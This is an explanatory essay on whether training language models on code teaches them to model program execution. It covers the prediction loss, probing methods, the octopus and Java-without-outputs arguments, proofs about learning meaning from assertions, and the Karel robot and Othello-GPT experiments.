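# Does training on code teach language models to model computation?

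## What it would mean for a language model to model computation

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text, given the text before it. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants, learn to do this from web pages, books and a great deal of source code. Source code consists of instructions for a computer, and the files seldom include the results of running them.

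Researchers disagree about whether a model trained on code also learns what the programs do. Maharaj, Saxena and Tamilselvam (2026), in *Beyond the Autoregressive Horizon*, a survey of models for code, hold that conventional models treat code purely as text and have no inherent grasp of how it runs. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, trained a small model only to predict text and concluded that it had come to represent the meaning of the programs it wrote. Part of this disagreement is real, and part comes from the word "understand", which covers several abilities that a model can have separately.

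### Learning by prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. In code, a token may be a variable name, an operator or a bracket. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), compares training to a game that the mathematician Claude Shannon used to study English. A player guesses a hidden passage piece by piece and is told the right answer after each miss. A model in training does the same over billions of tokens, and after its misses the training procedure adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens.

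The size of a miss has an exact definition, called the loss. At position *t* in a text it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next:

loss at *t* = −log p(true token at *t* + 1 | all tokens up to *t*)

With natural logarithms, the loss on a true token is 0.11 if the model gave it probability 0.9, 0.69 if it gave 0.5, and 4.61 if it gave 0.01. Training averages these losses over a stretch of text and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the average. When predicting the next token, the model always receives the true text so far, whatever it guessed earlier, as Jurafsky and Martin explain. The formula doesn't refer to running a program, and it gives a semicolon the same weight as the result of a long calculation.

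Almost all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network built from a stack of similar layers. Each token enters the stack as a vector, a list of numbers. In each layer, a step called attention first mixes information from the vectors of earlier tokens into each token's vector, giving more weight to the more relevant ones. A small network then transforms the vector at each position separately, and the layer adds both results to the vector it received. The stack usually has 12 to 96 layers or more, according to Jurafsky and Martin's 2025 draft chapter on transformers. The model uses the vector from the top layer to compute the probabilities for the next token.

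A model's activations are the numbers that pass through its layers as it processes a text. They change with the text, unlike the parameters, which are fixed after training. If a model tracks a variable's value as it works through a program, we should look for that value in the activations. The model also has the same number of layers to work out each token, whether the token is easy or hard.

Developers train a language model in stages. The first and largest stage, pretraining, is next-token prediction on a broad corpus of text and code. Mid-training continues next-token prediction on a smaller, more selective dataset. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang et al., 2025) describes it as a way to strengthen particular skills, including coding, without losing general ones. The term is recent, and *OctoThinker* (2025) repeats a report that it first appeared in an OpenAI job description in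 mid-2024. Because there is no standard definition, *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) supplies a working one, in which the mid-training data are smaller than the pretraining corpus, larger than the data used in the next stage, and still partly made up of general text.

Fine-tuning comes next and uses the same loss on examples of the behaviour the developers want, such as instructions paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from people's preferences or, in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, from an automatic check such as a test suite. A finished model's success at a coding task does not by itself show which stage of training produced the ability.

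### A program, its text and its run

Take a program of four statements:

`x = 3; y = x * 2; x = y - 1; print(x)`

A program's syntax is the form of its text, with names, operators and brackets in a permitted order. A parser can check the syntax without running the program. The program's semantics is what happens when a computer runs it. At any moment during the run, its state consists of the values of all its variables and the point the run has reached. The sequence of these states is the execution trace.

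| Statement just carried out | x | y | Next statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | no value | no value | `x = 3` |
| `x = 3` | 3 | no value | `y = x * 2` |
| `y = x * 2` | 3 | 6 | `x = y - 1` |
| `x = y - 1` | 5 | 6 | `print(x)` |
| `print(x)`, which displays 5 | 5 | 6 | none |

Computer scientists can cut a run finer than this. In the "small-step" style that Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, use for one of their two sets of rules, each rule covers one atomic step and acts on a pair, the code still to run and the current values. The third statement then takes three steps:

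(`x = y - 1`, x is 3, y is 6) → (`x = 6 - 1`, x is 3, y is 6) → (`x = 5`, x is 3, y is 6) → (nothing left, x is 5, y is 6)

One rule looks up y, another subtracts, and a third stores the result. Jin and Rinard take the meaning of a whole program to be the collection of all its traces, one for each possible input. The program above takes no input, so it has a single trace, while a sorting program has one for each list it could be given.

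A program can be syntactically valid and still fail when it runs. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a short loop that finds the integer square root of a number n. A second version adds a line that sets n to 0 and changes a later line to divide by n. A parser accepts both versions, but the second halts with an error.

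A model can predict many of the tokens in the four-statement file from common coding patterns. An equals sign is likely after a name that opens a statement, y is a common second name after x, and an opening bracket nearly always follows `print`. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 are harder to predict because the programmer could have chosen others, and no calculation would reveal the choice. Shannon's players also needed more correction where many continuations were possible. But no token in the file depends on working out the values of x and y, and the 6 and the 5 of the trace appear nowhere in it. A model could therefore predict all twenty tokens about as well as anyone can without multiplying anything.

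Suppose the programmer had added a comment at the end, `# prints 5`. The last token now depends on the result of running the program. A model that relies on surface patterns might favour 3, the number the file assigns to x, or spread its probability over several digits. A model that gives each of the ten digits an equal chance has a loss of 2.3 on that token, while a model that computes the answer has a loss near zero. Averaged over the 23 tokens of the longer file, the difference is about 0.1 per token. Prediction therefore rewards computing, but only where somebody has written a result down, as people do in comments, tests and documentation. Researchers have long disputed whether such a thinly spread reward can force a model to learn execution.

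### Five claims and their tests

To say that a language model "models computation" can be to make any of at least five claims. Theoretical arguments about text, experiments on the internals of small models, tests of large ones, and measurements of finished software bear on different claims, and support for one does not establish the others.

The least demanding claim is that the model writes plausible code. Researchers can test this by checking whether the model assigns high probability to the tokens of source files it has not seen, and by running a parser over the code it writes. A model that had learned coding conventions but could not do arithmetic would pass. It might also write programs that look right but do the wrong thing, a failure that Maharaj and colleagues attribute to next-token models in general. In their survey, they assume this in arguing for other architectures and do not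 measure it. A stricter test is to run the generated program and check its results, though a model may pass even that by reproducing a common solution from its training data.

A stronger claim is that the model represents program state internally, so that after it processes the third statement of the example, something in its activations stands for x being 5. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small classifier that they train on the activations while leaving the model itself unchanged. In the simplest case the probe computes *Wh* + *b*, where *h* is the vector of activations and *W* and *b* are numbers learned from programs whose states are known. If the probe reliably recovers the value of x on new programs, the activations contained that information.

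Two doubts remain after a success of this kind. Bau Lab's *Tutorial* on probing warns that high accuracy does not prove that the model uses the information. The activations might also record only the program's text, from which the probe has learned to calculate the state. Jin and Rinard addressed this second doubt by training more probes to read the same activations under altered meanings of the instructions. If the activations recorded only the text, these probes should do about as well with the altered meanings as with the true ones. To show that the model uses a value, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes to match.

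Another claim is only about behaviour, that the model can predict a program's output when asked. To test this, researchers show the model a program and an input, ask for the result, and compare the answer with a real run. But the model may answer from habit instead of following the program it is given. Marinov and colleagues describe a model that is shown a standard sorting routine with slightly altered loop bounds and still answers with the usual sorted list. A useful test therefore needs unfamiliar programs, or some measure of how much execution each question requires. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026), which compares 14 models, counts the decisions made in a program's loops during a run. A loop whose body tests two conditions involves three decisions on each pass, including whether to continue, and so six over two passes. If a model works through the loop step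 by step, small errors will accumulate as the number of passes grows, whereas a model that relies on how the loop looks has no reason to do worse.

It also matters whether the model may write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. For example, it might write "x is 3, y is 6, x becomes 5". Attention can draw on each written step when the model produces the next one, so a long calculation no longer has to fit into one pass through the layers. Thimmaiah and colleagues had models predict the final values of all variables in 162 short programs, with a median length of 19 lines. Llama 3.3 70B got 32% right when it answered at once and 75% with a chain of thought, and three other models gained between 31 and 40 points. An exam that allows a chain of thought tests whether the model can carry out a procedure in writing, where it can still make mistakes, rather than what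 the layers can work out in a single pass.

It is harder still to show that a model follows execution rules it has never seen. Thimmaiah and colleagues tested this by supplying a full set of rules for a small C-like language and then changing them. In one version, operators swap meanings, plus with minus and times with divide. Under those rules, the four-statement program sets y to 3 divided by 2, which is 1 in whole-number division, then sets x to 1 plus 1 and prints 2. A model that answers 5 has still computed something, but by the rules it learned in training. In the other version, symbols from the old Caucasian Albanian script replace the operators and keywords, and only the supplied rules define them.

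Most of the models could match the rules to plain descriptions almost perfectly, so the notation was not the main obstacle. With one of the two sets of rules, Llama 3.3 70B with a chain of thought scored 75% when the operators had their ordinary meanings, 56% when they were replaced with unfamiliar symbols, and 3% when they swapped meanings. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 100%, 84% and 41% in the same three conditions. Both models did worse with swapped meanings than with unfamiliar symbols, which is good evidence that they were applying the operators' usual meanings instead of the stated rules. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception, scoring 97% after the swap and 94% with unfamiliar symbols. On machine-generated programs with a median of 794 lines, however, it scored 69% under ordinary rules and 26% after the swap. All eleven models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

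Long answers might explain some of these failures, so Marinov and colleagues simplified the task. Models only had to decide whether a program would run or halt with an error and, if it would halt, name the rule it broke. The open-source coding models they tested still relied on the usual rules and did especially badly when the rules changed. These results don't show that a model cannot execute ordinary code. The clearest example is o3-mini, which had a perfect score on short programs under the usual rules but failed on most of them when the operators' meanings were swapped.

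The last claim is that the model uses such knowledge to build software. Researchers can give it real tasks, such as repairing a fault in a large existing program, and check whether the result works and whether the people responsible for the program would accept it. Success shows that the model can build software, but not that it uses knowledge of execution to do so, because a coding assistant with access to a computer can run the program and read the 5 off the screen. To test whether the model uses that knowledge, researchers need a comparison. For instance, they could set the same repairs for two models that differ only in whether their training included execution traces.

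## Whether program text alone can reveal what programs do

People write code and comments for reasons, often after running the program, and what they write depends on what the program did. Some people conclude that a model can predict such text perfectly only by reproducing whatever produced it. They usually cite a March 2023 interview with Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether a model that imitates people could ever surpass them. Sutskever replied that predicting the next token well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He said that people's behaviour comes from their thoughts, feelings and ideas, and that a good enough predictor could work these out from text and then extrapolate to a person with more insight than anyone alive.

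### Why good prediction might force a model to compute

Sutskever's argument, which he made about people, suits programs better, because a program and its input usually determine the output exactly. Programmers often write tests with assertions such as `assert total(cart) == 47`, which stop the run with an error unless the two sides are equal. A reader can calculate the 47 from the rest of the code.

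The argument becomes exact with a property of the loss. Let *p* stand for the true probabilities of the next token and *q* for the model's. Then

average loss = H(*p*) + D(*p*, *q*)

H(*p*) is the uncertainty that no predictor can remove, such as a programmer's free choice of a name. D(*p*, *q*), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise. If programmers always record results correctly, *p* gives the right value a probability of 1 wherever a result appears, and a model can reach the lowest possible loss only by doing the same for every program that might occur. Memorising answers would not be enough, because people can write an unlimited number of programs. Whatever its inner workings, such a model would compute the same results as the machine that runs the code, at least where people write results down.

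This argument is sound for a perfect predictor, but trained models are not perfect, and falling short may raise their loss only slightly. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model learns to work out the values in assertions, and so raises the probability of the right value from 0.1 to 0.9. Its loss on each of these tokens falls by ln 9, or about 2.2 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms). If such values make up one token in 10,000, the average loss over the corpus falls by only about 0.0002 nats. The model would gain roughly as much by raising the probability of a routine token that makes up a hundredth of the corpus from 0.50 to 0.51.

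A model could also get most of the reduction in loss by guessing. Programmers assert some values, such as 0, 1 and `True`, far more often than others, and the right value may already appear in the file. If such guesses raised the probability of the right value from 0.1 to 0.6, they would account for 1.8 nats of the 2.2-nat reduction without any calculation. Raising the probability to 0.9 would then lower the average loss by about 0.00004. A finite model might reach a lower loss by using its parameters for something else, and developers might stop training before it learned to compute.

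Small averages don't rule out such learning. At the same rate, a corpus of a trillion tokens would contain 100 million of these values, and each large error pushes the parameters towards a better answer. But the calculation does mean that a low overall loss is weak evidence of computing, because a model that executes code and one that guesses well could have almost the same loss. Sutskever himself, when Patel interviewed him again in *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". That is hard to reconcile with the idea that their low loss already reflects a full understanding of what produced the text.

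### Java without its outputs

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, take the opposite position, that a learner cannot get meaning from text alone, however much of it there is. They define form as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file, and meaning as the relation between a form and something outside language, usually what a speaker intends to communicate. In their best-known illustration, an octopus taps a telegraph cable between two islanders and learns to predict one of them well enough to take over the conversation. It can manage small talk, but when the other islander needs to make a weapon out of sticks to fight off a bear, the octopus cannot help because it has never connected the word "stick" with a stick.

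For programs, the meaning that lies outside the text is easier to define. Bender and Koller take the meaning of a Java program to be the function from its inputs to its outputs. They imagine developers training a language model on all the well-formed Java code on the code-sharing site GitHub, but giving it no compiler and no sample inputs or outputs. The developers may use any kind of model and train it for as long as they like. Then they ask it to run a program. Bender and Koller's point is that this test is ridiculous and patently unfair, because nothing in the training data shows how to execute the code.

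Suppose the training files held only bare instructions with meaningless names. They could be programs in Java, or in a language with the same grammar whose plus sign subtracts and whose minus sign adds. A learner with no other evidence could not tell which.

But the thought experiment assumes away the relevant evidence. Colleagues pointed out to Bender and Koller that the Java code on GitHub includes unit tests, which check whether a function returns the expected result for a given input. They conceded that a learner could conceivably acquire the meaning of Java from these tests, but added that the learner's developers would first have to equip it to recognise and interpret them, so it would no longer be learning from form alone.

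That condition seems too strict. Programmers usually write assertions that pass, so `assert x == 3` follows `x = 3` more often than `assert x == 4` does. A model can lower its loss by learning this regularity even if nobody has told it what a test is. The concession therefore applies more widely than Bender and Koller allow.

Other replies addressed the general claim. In *To Dissect an Octopus*, Michael (2020) sets out a reply in the tradition of Alan Turing, who proposed judging machines by their behaviour. An octopus judged by its written conversation needs to learn only which text to send, and it is not obvious why that should be impossible in principle. On this view, the useful question is which abilities can be learned from text. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) accepts the argument for definitions of meaning that involve a world outside language, but points out that no predictions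 follow from it about tasks carried out entirely in text. Predicting a program's output is such a task. People can type out the inputs and outputs of most programs, which they cannot do with a stick or a bear, so programs are a poor example of meaning that text can never contain.

Bender and Koller made one testable prediction. GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, failed to complete "Three plus five equals", and they argued that the problem was beyond any pure language model. Michael reports that the year they published, the blogger Gwern Branwen put their arithmetic questions to GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, which answered correctly. The web contains many small sums, so GPT-3 may have memorised the answers. Michael also warns against reading too much into failures, because predicting what people write is different from stating what is true. People are more likely to write "pigs fly" than "pigs walk",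 so a model that completes the phrase with "fly" has predicted them well.

### What a learner can get from assertions

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, formalized the dispute about unit tests by asking how much of a language's meaning a learner could work out from assertions. They made this evidence as generous as possible by letting the learner choose what to test, rather than rely on tests that programmers had written. The learner can pick any two expressions and any context, which is the code before and after them, and an "assertion oracle" returns 1 if the two have the same value there and 0 if they do not.

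With this help, the learner turns each expression into a representation, which corresponds to a language model's activations. A second procedure, which cannot consult the oracle, receives two representations and a context and decides whether the expressions are equal in that context. The learner "emulates" the meaning if this decision is right for every pair of expressions, in every context and in every language the learner might face.

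Emulation succeeds for languages that Merrill and colleagues call strongly transparent, where an expression has the same value wherever it can appear. Integer arithmetic is one, since `2+6` is 8 in any sum. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and asks the oracle whether each one equals the expression. One comparison per string is enough because context doesn't change the values. The learner stops at the first yes and represents the expression by that string's position in the order. The search stops at `8` for both `2+6` and `4+4`, so both get the same number. It always ends because it eventually reaches the expression itself, but the proof doesn't limit how long this takes.

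Ordinary programs are not strongly transparent, because they bind names to values. In `x = 2; x + 6`, the name `x` stands for 2, but it may stand for something else in another file. Merrill and colleagues built a family of tiny languages, based on Python, to show the problem this can cause. Every program defines a function `leq()` that returns whether a number n is less than M, and then prints either `leq()` or `True`. Each program has its own n, but all programs in a language share the same M, which can be any non-negative integer or infinity. The learner is not given its value.

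Suppose that M is infinite. Then `leq()` equals `True` in every program, and the oracle always returns 1. The learner must eventually stop querying the oracle, say after trying values of n up to 1,000. It would have received the same answers if M were 1,001, so it forms the same representations in both cases. The second procedure must therefore give the same answer for n = 2,000 in both cases, even though `leq()` is true in one language and false in the other. More queries don't help, because M could always lie just above the largest n that the learner has tried. So no algorithm can emulate every language in the family, which makes the task uncomputable.

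The result has a limited scope. All these programs are easy to run for anyone who knows M. Binding removes the property that the first proof relied on, but it does not rule out emulation in every language with variables. An emulator exists for any single language with computable values, since the language's rules could be built into it. The learner fails here because it faces infinitely many candidate languages, some of which agree on everything it has checked. If n has an upper limit, the learner can find what it needs to know about M by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions for a limit of one million. The definition also allows no mistakes, a standard that human programmers don't meet. Merrill and colleagues leave a more tolerant, probabilistic version as an open question.

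In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) tested whether a real language model would learn what the first proof shows is possible. They generated 819 million lines of the form a=b, where a and b are logical formulas with the same truth value, and trained a model to predict them. The model had 87 million parameters and the same design as the smallest GPT-2. A probe on its activations was 98.8% accurate at telling whether two new formulas had the same truth value, compared with 49.9%, about chance, for the same probe on an untrained model.

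Wu and colleagues then changed the language so that a "not" in one part of a formula could alter what "true" or "false" meant in another. Accuracy fell to 79.9%, so the loss of transparency made meaning harder, but not impossible, to learn. Leaving out lines that equate a formula with itself had a larger effect. When they did this with the original language, the probe did no better than chance, although every remaining line was a true equation. A model may therefore fail to learn from assertions even when its corpus contains them.

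### How real corpora differ

Bender and Koller's Java learner sees no inputs or outputs, but public code contains many of them. They appear in tests and comments, and programmers also publish logs and tutorials that show what a program printed. A log is more informative than the oracle of Merrill and colleagues, which only compares two expressions. One line that displayed M would solve the puzzle of `leq()`. Variable names help too, because for a model that has read English text about prices, `total = price + tax` is some evidence that the plus sign means addition.

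In other respects, a language model is at a disadvantage to the theoretical learner. It cannot make queries during pretraining, so it depends on what programmers wrote down. Programmers typically test a function on a few inputs and seldom record intermediate states. Some of their comments are out of date, and some of their assertions are wrong. The theoretical learner also has unlimited time to process each expression, while a transformer has a fixed number of layers for each token. Therefore, neither the impossibility proof nor the proof of success applies directly to models trained on real code.

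Researchers have taken the forcing argument furthest for ordinary language. In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) studied entailment. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. In their simplest case, speakers choose at random among the sentences they believe. Someone who believes "I have two cats" also believes "I have a cat", so after saying the first, they are as likely to say the second as to repeat the first. If the second sentence did not follow from the first, some of these speakers would not believe it, and it would be less likely than the repetition. The probabilities of a perfect model of their text would therefore be enough to determine which sentences entail which.

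Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen proved a similar result for more realistic speakers, who try to be informative and brief. But they calculated that estimating the probabilities by counting would take about 10 billion sentences to test entailment between four-word sentences, and about 10 million times as many for ten-word sentences. Models have to generalise because they learn from far less text than that.

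Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, applied the test to real models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2. On general collections of sentence pairs, it identified entailment well above chance, and it tended to work better with models that predicted text better. But the theory implies that speakers avoid saying what already follows from their previous words, so such sentences should be less probable, and the models instead gave them higher probabilities than others. A check of books, news and reviews suggested that this was because people repeat and explain themselves far more often than the theory's idealised speakers do. The models had learned something about meaning from text alone, even though the theory was wrong about how people write.

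Jin and Rinard offer their small model, trained on programs, as evidence against the view that models trained to predict text learn only surface patterns. However, its training text includes inputs and outputs before each program, which is the evidence Bender and Koller's learner lacks.

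## A model that learned to track a robot from programs

Jin and Rinard used a programming language so small that they could check every step of every program. They trained a model on half a million short programs, each with examples of its effect, but never showed it the intermediate states of their execution. Then they looked for those states in the model's activations. In their first paper on the work, *Evidence of Meaning in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2023), they claimed that language models "can learn meaning". In the version they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024, they claimed more narrowly that models can learn to represent the formal semantics of programs.

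### The robot and its programs

Karel is a teaching language, developed at Stanford in the 1970s, in which a program steers a robot around a grid. Jin and Rinard used an 8-by-8 grid with obstacles and markers, and five operations. `move` takes the robot one space forward unless an obstacle blocks it. `turnRight` and `turnLeft` turn it 90 degrees. `putMarker` adds a marker to the robot's space, up to ten, and `pickMarker` removes one if there is one. The robot hides any markers beneath it, and these don't count when a result is checked. Jin and Rinard left out Karel's loops and conditions, so each program is a plain list of operations, and each operation produces exactly one new state.

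They generated 500,000 random programs of 6 to 10 operations and ran each one on five random grids. Each training text contains the five input grids and their outputs, written row by row with one token per space (640 tokens in total), followed by the program. The text shows where the robot starts and ends up, but not its route.

Jin and Rinard trained a transformer with 350 million parameters from scratch, by next-token prediction, for about 2.5 billion tokens. It had never seen English or any other code, so it could not infer from the name `turnRight` what the command did.

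To test the model, they gave it 10,000 new sets of grids, made with programs of 1 to 10 operations, and had it write a program for each set by choosing the most probable operation at every step. A program was correct if it turned all five inputs into their outputs, even if it differed from the original program. By the end of training, 92.4% of the model's programs were correct.

The model acquired this ability late. During the first half of training, which Jin and Rinard call babbling, it wrote repetitive programs and got about 10% right. A fifth of the way through, it answered every test with nine `pickMarker` operations. This answer is sometimes right because it leaves the visible grid unchanged, as do about 12% of random programs of 1 to 10 operations, by a simple count.

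Over the next quarter of training, the model's programs became much more varied, and it got much better at predicting the tokens of unseen programs. But by the end of this phase, which Jin and Rinard call syntax acquisition, only 25% of its programs were correct. In the last quarter, which they call semantics acquisition, the share rose to over 90%. Variety hardly changed, and token prediction kept improving at its earlier rate, so the loss alone would not have revealed the rise in correctness. The model also came to write shorter programs, on average, than those in its training data, so it had learned something other than how to imitate typical training programs, although always choosing the most probable operation may explain part of the difference in length.

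### Reading the robot's state

At intervals of about 5% of training, Jin and Rinard recorded the model's activations as it wrote programs. They averaged these over the layers to get one vector of 1,024 numbers for each operation, and ran the programs to pair each vector with the robot's true state. Then they trained probes to read from the vectors the robot's position relative to its starting point, the direction it faced, and whether an obstacle was directly ahead. They did not probe for markers. Their score is the geometric mean of the three accuracies, which is the cube root of their product.

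The model uses each vector to choose an operation, and the "current" state is the state after that operation. A probe for the current state therefore has to read the result of an operation that is not yet in the text.

At the end of training, a linear probe scored 63.2%, a probe with one hidden layer 79.1%, and a probe with two hidden layers 82.3%. The higher scores are not necessarily stronger evidence, because a more powerful probe can do more of the calculation itself.

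Over the second half of training, the probes' scores rose along with the share of correct programs. A straight line accounts for 82% to 90% of the variation, depending on the probe. This is weaker evidence than those percentages suggest, because it comes from about ten snapshots of a single training run in which both quantities were rising.

Jin and Rinard also considered whether the model was only recalling states it had seen as outputs. Every training program had at least six operations, so no training text showed the state that a program reached after one to five. At these depths, the two-layer probe still read the direction correctly 87% to 89% of the time. Its accuracy on position fell from 93% after one operation to 75% after five and 63% after eight. We would expect this decline if the model updates the position step by step and its errors accumulate, though the robot could also be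 in more places after a longer program. The linear probe read direction best after six operations, the shortest length in the training data, which suggests some recall as well.

The probes could also read future states. The two-layer probe scored 79.2% one operation ahead and 77.3% two ahead. Jin and Rinard compared these scores with a baseline that assumes the robot's current state will not change, which scored 83.9% one operation ahead and 75.6% two ahead. This baseline is demanding because it starts from the true current state, which the probe does not have. Only the two-layer probe beat it, and only at two operations ahead, by 1.7 points. Jin and Rinard conclude that the model encodes what it intends to write. But the output grids already show where the robot has to end up, which could explain part of the probe's success.

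### Giving the operations new meanings

The activations might still record only the text (the starting grids and the operations so far), with the probes computing the state from that record. Jin and Rinard call this the syntactic record hypothesis. They tested it by changing what the operations mean, a control they call the semantic probing intervention.

The researchers kept the model, the programs it had written and the recorded activations unchanged, but gave the operations new meanings. Running the same programs from the same starting grids then produced new robot states. The researchers trained new probes to read these states from the old activations, and compared the new probes' scores with those of the original probes. They did this with two sets of new meanings.

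| Operation | "Flip" meaning | "Adversarial" meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `turnRight` | turn left | move |
| `turnLeft` | turn right | turn right |
| `move` | move | turn left |
| `putMarker` | put a marker | turn left |
| `pickMarker` | pick up a marker | turn right |

Suppose the robot faces north on an open grid and the program is `turnRight; move; turnLeft`. Under the ordinary rules, the robot ends one space to the east. Under the flip rules it ends one space to the west, and under the adversarial rules one space to the north. It ends up facing north in all three cases.

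A probe that reads a list of operations can learn that `turnRight` means "move" as easily as that it means "turn right". If the activations instead contain the robot's true position, say one space to the east, the new probe has to convert that into one space to the north. It can't do this reliably, because programs that end in the same place under the original meanings may end in different places under the new ones. A lower score with the new meanings is therefore evidence that the activations contain more than a list of operations. The model is never given the new meanings, unlike the models to which Thimmaiah and colleagues gave altered rules.

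The scores for the current state, in percent, fell in every case:

| Probe | Ordinary meanings | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

The drop was between 1.7 and 5.9 points with the flip meanings, and between 6.2 and 12.4 with the adversarial ones. A small drop is unsurprising for the flip meanings because they make the robot follow the mirror image of its true path unless an obstacle interferes. A probe that finds the true position in the activations can then reflect it. During the babbling phase the flip meanings made almost no difference, as expected if the model had not yet learned what the operations do.

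These results are evidence that the activations contain more than a record of tokens, but they don't show that such a record is absent. With the adversarial meanings, the two-layer probe still scored 76.1%, and it scored 83.1% for the state two operations earlier, only 2.3 points below its score with the ordinary meanings. So the activations also seem to contain much of what a probe needs to work out the state by other rules.

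### A stricter control

Later in 2024, the same researchers described faults in this control in *Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024). They point out that the adversarial meanings make the probe's task harder. Under the ordinary rules, `putMarker` and `pickMarker` have no effect on the robot's position or direction, but under the adversarial rules they turn the robot. The probe then has more turns to follow, so it might score lower regardless of what the activations contain.

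They also point out that the model had been given the output grids, which came from running the programs under the ordinary rules. Its activations could therefore carry information from those grids about the true final state, even if the model wasn't tracking the program. That information would help the original probes more than the new ones.

Another test in the original study suggests that this second fault matters. Jin and Rinard replaced every output with an empty grid and had the model read the programs that had generated the test instead of writing its own. The two-layer probe scored 63.8% for the current state and 82.5% for the state one operation earlier, when the relevant operation was already in the text. The drop with the flip meanings shrank to at most 0.7 points. The drop with the adversarial meanings remained, at 4 to 15 points, but those are the meanings that make the task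 harder.

In the follow-up, Jin and Rinard corrected both faults. They used random programs of 1 to 15 operations and replaced each output grid with a copy of its input. They also exchanged the meanings of only the three operations that don't involve markers, so that `turnRight` meant "turn left", `turnLeft` meant "move" and `move` meant "turn right". All the operations are equally common in random programs, so exchanging their meanings only renames them. A model trained under the new rules would learn them exactly as easily as this model learned the old ones. If the probes do better with the old rules, the reason must be what the model learned in training.

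The probes scored higher with the old rules. At depths where the training texts had included final states, the difference was about 12 points for the one-layer probe and 15 for the two-layer probe. At other depths, it was about 4 and 7 points. The scores were only between about 48% and 58%, much lower than in the original experiment, so the model's record of the robot's state was far from complete when it had no outputs to read.

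In another version, Jin and Rinard swapped only left and right, and the difference was noise around zero. They explain that this swap only mirrors the robot's path, and argue that one fair comparison with a positive result is enough. That is reasonable, since the left–right swap can hardly detect tracking even where it exists. For the same reason, the small flip drops in the original study are weak evidence, and the case for tracking depends on comparisons in which `move` changes its meaning.

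Other researchers have recreated the training task. *Future Token Prediction* (2024) compares small transformers trained on a million similar programs, some to predict only the next token and others to predict several tokens ahead. Those trained to predict further ahead wrote correct programs more often. The comparison covers only the finished programs and uses no probes, so it doesn't test whether the models tracked the robot.

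### How far the result reaches

Nobody equipped this model to interpret its grids, but it still learned something about the states between them. This is good evidence against Bender and Koller's condition on learning from unit tests.

The conditions were very favourable, however. Every program came with five complete inputs and outputs, which ordinary source code rarely has, and the model could not choose the right operations without relating those operations to the grids. Working out what a program did also helped the model predict the grids themselves, whose tokens the loss covers too. A model that inferred the robot's route from the first few pairs could predict the later outputs better.

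The language was also very simple, with no variables, loops or branches and about 12 million possible programs of 6 to 10 operations. A model can follow one of these programs by updating the robot's state once per token. A loop of a few tokens can require hundreds of updates, and the experiment didn't test whether a model would learn to make them. It shows that next-token prediction can produce a partial record of program state in this language, but the result may not extend to the Python or Java in a typical training corpus.

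The experiment also doesn't show that the model uses this record to write its programs. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) sets out an account of representation in which a pattern of activations represents something only if the system uses the information in its task and can also get it wrong. By that standard, the Karel probes establish a correlation but don't settle whether the model represents the robot. Rinard told MIT News in 2024 that the results were consistent with the model using its internal picture of the robot, but that the experiments were not designed to find out whether it does.

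An earlier experiment on the board game Othello did test this. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data contained only lists of moves, with no board or rules, yet the model's top predicted move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Probes with a hidden layer predicted the contents of each square from the model's activations with an error rate of 1.7% at the best layer, compared with at least 25% for the same kind of probe on an untrained model.

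Li and colleagues then edited the board inside the model. They picked a square and adjusted the activations until the probe's output changed to a different state, for example from a white disc to a black one. They did this in several successive layers, because later layers otherwise tended to restore the original board. They then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board, counting as errors both the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it missed. The edit reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12. It worked just as well on positions that no legal game could reach, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The model could not have memorised those positions, so it must have been using the board in its activations to choose moves.

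Linear probes had done badly on Othello-GPT, with error rates above 20%. But *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) shows that a linear edit also changes the predicted moves if the discs are described as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. A poor score from a linear probe, such as the 63.2% for Karel, may therefore reflect how the researchers described the state. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the probing with seven language models, including versions of Llama and Mistral, and concluded that all seven had learned the layout of the board. However, *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) points out that such tasks are too complex to show exactly which regularities in the data produce the internal map.

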